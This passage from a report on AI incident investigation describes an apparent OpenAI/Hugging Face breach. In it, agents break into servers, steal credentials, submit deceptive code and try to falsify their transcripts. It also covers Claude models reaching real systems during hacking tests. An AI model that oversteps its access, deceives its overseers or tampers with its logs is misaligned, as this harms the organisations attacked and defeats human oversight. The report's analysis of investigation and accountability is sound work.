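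Someone who accepts only the management explanation might recommend stronger isolation and clear authority to stop a test, then put the same model back to work. Retraining the model would address the alignment explanation, but on its own it might leave the next on-call team just as unsure of what to do. OpenAI has promised to do both kinds of work, but outsiders can't yet judge how well it has done either.

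### The official inquiries

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has also used both explanations. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called decisions by OpenAI's leadership "reckless" but also cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he objected particularly to OpenAI continuing its tests after it had detected the behavior, which Nguyen and colleagues also emphasize. He therefore criticizes the managers while treating the models as a danger in themselves.

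State officials asked for evidence about both early on. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself. The Jerusalem Post reported Alabama's separate investigation later that month. The main inquiries are these:

| Investigator | Known steps |
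|---|---|
| Attorneys general of 15 states | Told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records |
| Alabama's attorney general | Opened an investigation in August |
| A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | Hawley sent 16 questions in September, due by 1 October |
| Federal Trade Commission | Under investigation by the end of September |
| California's attorney general | Served a subpoena as part of a continuing investigation |
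| Attorneys general of Montana and Florida | Also making inquiries |

Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* identifies the Senate subcommittee, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators of both parties sent separate queries. In the House, Representative Greg Casar received OpenAI's answers on 31 August. His office objected in a follow-up letter that a few days of supervised access for investigators OpenAI had picked was no substitute for releasing the evidence.

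State attorneys general may have another way to press OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks the promises OpenAI made when it restructured, says the attorneys general had already secured commitments about this kind of safety decision. It argues that OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which kept control over safety, must answer for how the company handled the incident. That gives investigators a specific body to question, rather than OpenAI as a whole.

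On 3 November, Nguyen and colleagues described the inquiries as ongoing. They wrote that nearly everything known about the incident came from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research, so official investigators had added little to the public evidence by then. In early December, it was unclear whether any of the investigators had reached a conclusion. Investigators who can demand documents could establish who approved the restart on 7 July and whether that person had heard about the alert ten days earlier.

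## Who writes the account and what they can see

Hugging Face could see an intruder on its servers but could not tell whose it was. OpenAI had access to the agents' reasoning and to the staff who had let the test continue. Evidence is scattered like this after most AI failures, so what authors can explain depends on which parts they can reach. Authors also differ in what they could lose from an unwelcome finding.

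| Author | What they can obtain | What they have to lose | Causes they are best placed to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything it has kept, including training records | Lawsuits, customers, trade secrets | Any, including a defect in the model |
| Its law firm | Emails and staff interviews, as far as the client allows | Future clients | Who knew what, and whom they told |
| Invited evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Access next time | The model's behavior |
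| Public investigators | Documents and testimony, often by subpoena | Political support | Design, management and weak regulation |
| Courts | Evidence that bears on the claims, by order | Little, but the parties may settle first | A broken duty or contract |
| Journalists | What their sources will tell them | Sources and credibility | Ignored warnings and internal disputes |
| Those harmed | Their own records | Privacy, compensation | How the harm reached them |

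Normally, only the company can rerun the model and search its training data, but it also decides when to stop looking. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. That should give readers more confidence in the account of how the agents broke in, because CrowdStrike specializes in investigating break-ins, than in the explanation of why managers restarted the tests.

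A company's first diagnosis can also be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models taking hacking tests had broken into real organizations' systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed two alignment problems as well as the company's operational security.

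In a longer assessment, Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An outsider with the same transcript and no way to rerun the model would probably have accepted the first explanation and concluded that the test only needed better isolation.

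Law firms rarely examine the technology in depth. Cruise's lawyers, for example, examined its dealings with regulators and left the technical analysis of the car to engineers. Legal privilege usually lets the client decide whether anyone else reads the findings, so the reports that become public are mostly ones the client was willing to release or felt it had to.

Courts can force a company to hand over records, which is how the jury in Miami learned of the Tesla driver's 23 strikeouts. But a judge has no reason to look further once the claim is decided. The tribunal in the Air Canada case, for example, never needed to know how the chatbot worked. Journalists can't force a company to release records and do best where employees are unhappy enough to talk, so they tend to find organizational causes. They also seldom have the means to test a model.

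The people harmed are often the first to know that something has happened. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports. But Hugging Face's analysts could not have seen from their own systems that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Hugging Face also employs security engineers, whereas a patient whose insurer has refused to pay for care may have only a letter to go on.

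Such people are still worth asking. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an emergency-room study in which staff reports were the most useful for discovering new incidents, but reports from patients and their families also uncovered some. Its authors, Wei and Heim, expect knowledge of AI failures to be at least as spread out, because many companies handle a model between training and use.

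### Three researchers and six days at OpenAI

The only outsiders to publish a detailed study of the agents' behavior in the Hugging Face incident were there by OpenAI's invitation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR set out the terms in some detail:

- OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July.
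- They could address seven agreed questions. Six resembled questions from METR's own proposal for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior.
- They could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR could describe the general terms and say whether an important redaction remained unexplained.
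- OpenAI paid no fee, but it let them use its models free of charge, to the value of roughly $400,000.

OpenAI had a defensible reason for withholding the model. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Without access, the researchers could not run the repeated trials that METR had asked for in its proposal. The agreed scope also excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model. The researchers could therefore describe the agents' actions at great length, but readers must rely solely on OpenAI's account of how training led to them.

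The choice of data mattered nearly as much as the choice of questions. During the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts, covering nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" once it had the fuller data. If OpenAI had not invited the researchers back, the published account might well have attributed a different motive to the agents.

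The researchers used AI agents to read most of the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out.

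METR and Redwood both defend the arrangement as an "excellent precedent". During its own investigation, OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, let the researchers question nine of its staff, and extended the visit when the researchers complained of gaps. The researchers' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

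Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers. They object that the company that built the model decided who investigated it and what they saw, and that the same will be true next time. Cotra, one of the three investigators, agreed that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering. A reader commenting on the report on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and asked that investigators have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB.

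The best evidence for the critics is a footnote in which METR's own researchers wrote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had affected some judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their candor is a reason to believe them. But an NTSB investigator doesn't have to worry about losing access, because an airline cannot decline the next investigation.

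### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR better terms for an inquiry into its own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

Expecting an outside review apparently made Anthropic check its own work more carefully, even before METR reported anything. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that batch while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

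METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents by early December 2026. Two of its other studies of Anthropic show how much the terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the three reviewers changed none of their conclusions while it checked the text.

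Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("six independent evaluators move into Anthropic", 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

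That exception can be very large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check the reasoning. An investigator tracing a fault back to training would probably have the same problem, because the evidence would be the details developers most want to keep from competitors.

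Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center shared with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR did not change its conclusions when Anthropic checked its review of the risk report, but this is weak evidence of independence, because Anthropic may not have objected to them. It also doesn't address Anthropic's power to withdraw METR's authority, which would be a concern even if the evaluator had no social ties to the industry.

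### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside investigator also depends on employees who are willing to talk, and in early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI first said they had broken company protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

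The researchers replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told he was fired for how he did it. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", which it did not describe, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

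Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the material. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, since any company that admits evaluators needs rules about what its staff can hand over, but it has published too little to show that the researchers broke one. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the letter warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees. That effect doesn't depend on who was right, because a colleague who has to answer METR's questions after the next incident will remember that somebody lost a job in a dispute about talking to METR.

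California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers able to deal with it. It doesn't cover private evaluators, even those the company has invited.

### What companies have to report

When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted laws requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California and New York followed later that year. Most of these rules require companies to notify an authority promptly of an incident, but require little explanation of why it happened.

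| Rule | Deadline | What it requires about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, less for deaths or widespread disruption | The company reports once a causal link to the system is reasonably likely, then investigates |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A short, plain statement of what happened |
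| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same as California |

Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, bars a company from altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes of a failure until it has informed the authorities. This helps investigators because a developer can otherwise replace a model within hours, for good reasons, and leave nobody able to reproduce the fault. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the act's main requirements for high-risk systems.

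For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice goes further than any of the laws. Companies that sign it agree to provide a root-cause analysis, including the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind those outputs, and any safeguards that failed. To do this properly, a company would have to distinguish the model's role from that of the system around it, but it would not have to explain what in training had produced the behavior.

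California's law requires companies to report an incident's date, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A company could comply in one paragraph without giving a cause. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so engineers elsewhere will learn little beyond the state's anonymized annual summary. The New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline but doesn't require a much fuller explanation.

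Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien conclude in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that neither of these laws, nor a similar one in Illinois, is likely to compel answers about the incident, because it probably fell below the reporting thresholds. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if someone is injured or killed. The state's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, and the agents did try to falsify their transcripts. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could dispute that it did. The developer is the first to judge whether it has anything to report.

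The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the administration and AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic describes its part as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor already inside the company could be very useful after an incident, but only if the contract lets the auditor investigate it.

### How aviation investigates

Critics of OpenAI's arrangement repeatedly cite aviation, where the legal model dates from the mid-twentieth century. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each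 send a representative. The investigating authority must be independent.

In the United States, the NTSB has been fully separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticize the regulator as freely as it criticizes the airline. It can subpoena witnesses and records, but it also relies on the companies involved, because a manufacturer knows its own aircraft best. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions can become parties to the investigation and supply technical staff, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. Parties help collect the facts and can propose findings, but only the board writes the analysis and determines the probable cause.

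The NTSB also controls what parties may publish during an investigation. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, after Tesla released details suggesting that the driver had ignored warnings. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. OpenAI, by contrast, published its own account of the Hugging Face incident on the same day as METR's. OpenAI's account was informed by METR's work, but METR had not been able to read that account beforehand.

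US law bars the use of any part of the board's report in a civil suit for damages, so that a manufacturer's engineers can help investigators without fearing that a jury will hear the board's conclusion. The board's regulations do allow litigants to use its investigators' factual reports, so an injured passenger can't cite the official opinion about the cause but can still use most of the evidence. This arrangement worked well in the Tempe investigation, where Uber cooperated and the board still published a long list of the company's failings.

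Aviation learns from workers' reports as well as from crashes. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programs through which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collects reports from pilots, dispatchers, flight attendants, technicians and other workers. If AI had a similar program, the team that saw OpenAI's agents communicating in May might have had somewhere outside the company to report it.

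The party system's obvious weakness is that a manufacturer's engineers learn what happened before the victims do and have an interest in one answer over another. The NTSB manages this by including several parties with opposing interests. If Boeing's engineers blame the pilots, for example, the airline's engineers will soon object. OpenAI's postmortem lacked this check because OpenAI was the only company involved.

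### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to apply this model to software. In February 2022, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to review major security incidents. Its members came from government and the technology industry, and it had no subpoena power.

Its best-known report, from April 2024, examined an intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also corrected Microsoft's own postmortem. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained the key. By November it had admitted to the board that this was inaccurate, but it left the explanation up for customers to read for about four more months. It amended the post in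 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

So a board with no legal power to demand evidence could still change what a very large company said about itself. Microsoft sells a great deal to the government and could hardly refuse to cooperate, but a company less dependent on those sales might have refused. Some board members worked for Microsoft's competitors, which required recusals and gave critics an easy objection.

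The board's main weakness was that the administration could end it at will, whereas abolishing the NTSB would require Congress to pass a law. In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and it never finished that investigation.

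### A board for AI

Interest in an AI equivalent grew quickly after the summer's incidents. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on AI agent incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The organizers had titled the hearing "Rogue AI", which largely set the framing of blame before anyone testified. In November, during the week of outages, lawmakers of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

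More modest proposals would improve the information the government receives. Covino and colleagues want standard rules for reporting incidents that involve models a company uses only internally. The rules would set what a report must contain, who receives it and when it is due, and agencies would be able to verify the reports. They also want Congress to ask every leading developer how often its agents exceeded their authority in the past year, and how many of those incidents it disclosed to anyone. The second number would show how much the public record depends on what companies choose to publish.

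One serious objection to a board is that it would be too slow. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, and in that time an AI developer would have replaced the model several times. But the NTSB issued a preliminary report within about ten weeks, and an AI board could do the same. A late report may still be useful, because a habit that training produced in one model may well appear in its successor.

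Secrecy is a harder problem, because investigators would need training data and perhaps the model itself, which companies guard from competitors and governments guard from foreign spies. The NTSB handles trade secrets routinely, but a leaked model that can break into computers does more damage than a leaked drawing of a wing. A board would also have to recruit from the few companies whose staff understand such models, which would recreate the close ties that Gyges complains about.

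Investigators may also not know how to find the cause of an AI failure. When an aircraft breaks up, a metallurgist can usually find the crack. Anthropic had its own models, its own training records and every reason to look, but it still could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning it found in Claude Mythos 5. This is probably the strongest argument against expecting a board to produce findings like the NTSB's. It is a weak argument against having one, because investigators with subpoenas could still establish who restarted a test and what they knew, rerun the model to find out how often it misbehaves, and have other developers try the same test on their own models.

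Jackson and Ford accept that government control has pitfalls and that nobody has agreed on what systematic outside monitoring should look like or who would enforce it. Copying only aviation's no-blame investigations would be a mistake. The NTSB can ignore blame because the FAA can ground an aircraft and the courts will compensate the families. No federal agency certifies AI models before release, and courts are only beginning to decide who is liable for the harm they cause. If Congress barred lawyers from using an AI investigation board's conclusions before setting up similar enforcement and compensation, a company could cooperate fully and read a candid account of its failures, and no one would have the power to make it change anything.

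## What AI incident databases record

No public board investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates crashes, so the closest thing to a shared record is a few databases. The people who run them have no investigators and mostly collect published news reports. Their entries usually record what went wrong and who was hurt, but seldom the cause of the failure.

Sean McGregor, an AI safety researcher, started the AI Incident Database with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and it opened in November 2020. He modeled it on aviation's accident databases and hoped that engineers, product managers and risk officers would use it to avoid repeating one another's mistakes. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes an incident and whether the database already has an entry for it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha,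 Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by the first half of 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Richards and colleagues add that most people submit a single report, while the few who submit hundreds are current or former editors. A small group so has a lot of influence over what the database contains.

The OECD's monitor relies much less on people. It takes clusters of news articles from a media-tracking service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. The software processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the event can be recorded as a second incident. Some entries are articles about a trend rather than a specific event.

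| Collection | Where entries come from | Who or what selects them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Clusters of news articles | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the first half of 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Public submissions and news reports | Human editors | More than 850 entries in 2022 |

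Some incidents are counted in more than one of these totals. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three collections, removed OECD entries that did not describe actual harm, and merged duplicates. By September 2026 the combined set had 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of which only the OECD monitor had recorded.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. Read literally, "sudden" would exclude harm that builds up over years, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) instead records weaknesses in AI systems. It follows the example of a long-running program that gives each publicly known software flaw a standard identifier. An AVID entry could in principle describe a defect in a model before it had hurt anyone.

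### One entry, from news report to record

Incident 2 in the AI Incident Database shows how much information gets lost between an accident and its database entry. On 5 December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) compares the database entry with two of the news reports behind it. According to one report, an "automated machine" punctured the can, leaving one worker in critical condition and another 54 in need of treatment. The other report attributed the accident to a robot, said 24 workers were in hospital, and commented that Amazon "hardly is at fault in this instance".

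Editors link reports to incidents by hand. Two reports, for example, belong to an entry titled "Warehouse robot ruptures can of bear spray and injures workers", whose one-sentence description mentions the robot and the 24 workers in hospital. The description omits a remark in one of the reports that excused Amazon, so a reader has to open the original article to find it.

The main fields of an entry are the date, a description, the alleged developers, deployers and harmed parties, and a list of reports. Only the description could include a cause, and in this entry it covers what the robot did but not why. The machine may have misjudged where the can was, the packaging may have been damaged, or someone may have chosen a bad place to store aerosols. Each explanation would implicate different people. The official investigation also referred only to "an automated machine", so it is unclear whether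 a trained model was involved.

Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to classify the same incident, which it labeled a "lack of robustness" in an AI system, with Amazon as the deployer. That is a reasonable guess, but the model had only the entry and its linked articles to go on.

The developer and deployer fields do not record blame. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's customer-support chatbot to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts, and the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Counting deployers to find out whom people blame would therefore group the attackers with the company they attacked.

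Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the fields of three incident databases and found plenty of information about what an observer can see, such as the place, the industry and the injury. They found very little about the underlying factors, which might be in the training data, the system's inputs or a recent change to the model. Borrowing terms from biology, they call the observable features an incident's phenotype and the underlying factors its genotype. They recommend recording longer timelines that include changes to the data and any retraining.

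They also thought that AI failures tended to be specific to one system and setting, unlike aircraft failures, which often come from a part that many aircraft share. That was more accurate in 2022, before so many companies built on the same few models. Entries would be more useful if they consistently named the model and its version.

### Labels added afterwards

Researchers have tried to supply the missing causes by labeling entries afterwards. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, an expert records what a system was for, what technique it used, and which technical fault probably produced the harm. For example, the goal might be face recognition, the method a neural network, and the fault training data that under-represented some groups. The expert marks each label as "known" or "potential", copies the passage that supports it, and explains the choice. Other experts can check the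 reasoning and upgrade or downgrade the label when more evidence appears.

This is the closest the database comes to recording a model-level defect, and the two levels of confidence are a good idea. But experts had labeled only 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues published *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* in 2024. Richards and colleagues wrote a year later that no incident had such labels, which seems to be a mistake. The taxonomy covers only technical faults, so it has no labels for a deepfake that worked as its maker intended, or for a manager who ignored a warning.

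The other prominent set of labels comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Its harm taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which is hard to observe directly and often depends on social norms. It also distinguishes harm that occurred from near misses. By 2024, 214 entries had these labels, which describe the result of a failure but give little information about its source.

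CSET later turned to how harm comes about. After studying more than 200 incidents, Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, described six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that generate fake nude images |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Hateful speech in cloned celebrity voices |
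| Attack | Someone manipulates the system itself | Prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | A program in Arkansas that miscalculated hours of home care |
| Failure of human oversight | Supervisors miss the system's errors or don't overrule them | Reviewers who accepted implausible accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad effects in its setting | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours |

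She tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 entries and linked 89 of them to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. In 48 cases she could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders usually can't find out whether someone built a model to do harm.

A mechanism is a step in the chain of events, and people can still disagree about who should answer for it. The count of 89 cases out of 200 therefore doesn't establish that the technology was to blame in those cases. In Arkansas, the program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the hours wrong for more than 19 percent of the people in the scheme. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. One could blame the program, the vendor that wrote it, or the agency that kept using it despite complaints.

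Hoffmann acknowledges that mechanisms can also overlap. Her example of failed oversight is an English test that immigrants to Britain had to pass. Voice-recognition software, which was supposed to catch people who had sent someone else to take the test, flagged 97 percent of the recordings over three years. Reviewers nevertheless declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government canceled visas as a result. The reviewers should have realized that something was wrong, but the software had also failed by flagging nearly every recording. An engineer who saw only the label "failure of human oversight" might retrain the reviewers and leave the software unchanged.

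### Companies' responses

The database's editors hoped companies would supply the details journalists lacked. In 2023 they began tagging reports as "responses" if they were public, official statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledged an incident. Ideally, a response would also serve as a short postmortem, explaining what had happened, why, and what would change.

Richards and colleagues examined a March 2025 copy of the database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, across 48 incidents, but 97 percent of these did not meet the editors' own definition. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but uses 163 elsewhere, which fits the percentage.) The five included Microsoft's post about Tay, a report from the operator of a security robot that had run into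 a 16-month-old boy, and Google's statement about its Gemini chatbot, which had produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The companies said they intended to learn and improve, but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

Many of the other tagged reports were reactions from victims, lawmakers and other outsiders. The rest were indirect acknowledgments, typically a spokesperson's comments to a journalist, which often blamed a supplier or a customer. When reporters accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher replied that the articles came from another company, which had assured it that humans had written and edited them. Even if the supplier did say this, the publisher had chosen the supplier and published the articles under the magazine's name.

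The second case concerned a program from Epic Systems, a hospital software company. The program predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at a hospital found that it made far more errors than Epic had advertised. A spokesperson answered that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice".

This shifts the question from how well the model worked to how well hospitals had set it up, which may be partly fair, since patients differ between hospitals. The claim is also easy to test by running the model on the same patient records, first as Epic delivered it and then after careful tailoring. If tailoring removed most of the errors, Epic would have a point, although it would still have to explain why it had advertised better results than customers got without tailoring. If the errors persisted, the fault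 would be in the model. The spokesperson's statement, at least as Richards and colleagues quote it, includes no such comparison.

Richards and colleagues found that incidents were less likely to have a recorded response when the responsible company was easy to identify. The same organization had developed and deployed the system in about 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4 percent of the database, but 29 percent of the incidents with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes. After students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of their classmates, editors tagged 21 reports as responses, covering parents, the school, the police and legislators. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded action partly because the victims had no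 obvious legal recourse. The evidence is tentative, because only 48 incidents had responses and editors applied the tag loosely.

They also noticed a shift in how reporters treated Tesla. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one journalist blamed the company instead of the driver, pointing out that this was the third such collision with an emergency vehicle. A distracted driver is a believable explanation for one crash, but it becomes less convincing each time another driver has a similar crash. A database can make such repetition easier to spot by collecting the earlier cases in one place.

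Companies rarely report AI incidents in their financial filings either. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7 percent) themselves. The filings have to cover only what would matter to an investor, so the omissions are not necessarily improper. Companies' internal records may be much fuller, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot analyze them.

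### What the editors learned, and a proposed form

Paeth and colleagues, several of whom have worked on the AI Incident Database for years, describe recurring difficulties in recording incidents. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch benefits scandal, they could not find out exactly when the problematic algorithm came into use, and the harm to families continued long after the accusations. Some failures repeat, because one system can fail thousands of people in the same way. Others affect society as a whole without an identifiable victim, as when a recommendation system spreads false claims about an election.

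The last difficulty is uncertainty about the facts, especially about causes, because the editors often cannot check whether the harm would have happened anyway. Some of the evidence is private, and some is permanently lost because nobody kept the logs or a customer had changed the system. The editors therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report. They recommend recording uncertainty openly, as the "known" and "potential" labels do, and think it should not stop anyone from collecting incidents.

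Database totals are hard to interpret because one entry can cover many similar incidents. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because some entries summarized problems across a whole service. The number of entries rose sixfold, far less than the estimated number of conversations, and neither increase is adjusted for growth in the number of chatbot users.

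A better reporting form could prevent some of these problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) proposes one that developers, deployers, users or third parties could send to an outside body. Reporters state their role, name the model and its version, and describe how the system was being used, including its autonomy and its access to tools. They can mark dates and the scale of the harm as known, estimated or unknown, and can file follow-up reports as they learn more.

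The form keeps what happened apart from why. In the first part, reporters describe only the system's observable behavior, with the instruction to "avoid causal explanations". Later they describe the factors they suspect, both technical and human, and tick any that apply from this list:

- data issue
- model issue
- system issue
- deployment context
- user behavior
- organizational context
- governance or policy gaps
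- external factors
- unknown

A form that lets reporters tick several causes would be better than a single description field. Reporters wouldn't have to choose between blaming the user and blaming the model, and they could tick "unknown" if they hadn't found the cause. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane could have ticked "system issue" for Railway's API, "deployment context" for the stray token and "model issue" for the agent's guess.

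But he would have had little evidence for the last of these. Reporters mark how sure they are of a date, but the form has no place to show how strong the evidence for each factor is. A company could easily tick "user behavior" on a suspicion, and a customer could tick "model issue" on an equally weak one. The form also has no field for planned changes, so a later reader could not compare the suspected causes with the repairs. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how much causal information a first report should contain, and note that vague questions tend to produce uninformative answers.

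### Counting who gets the blame

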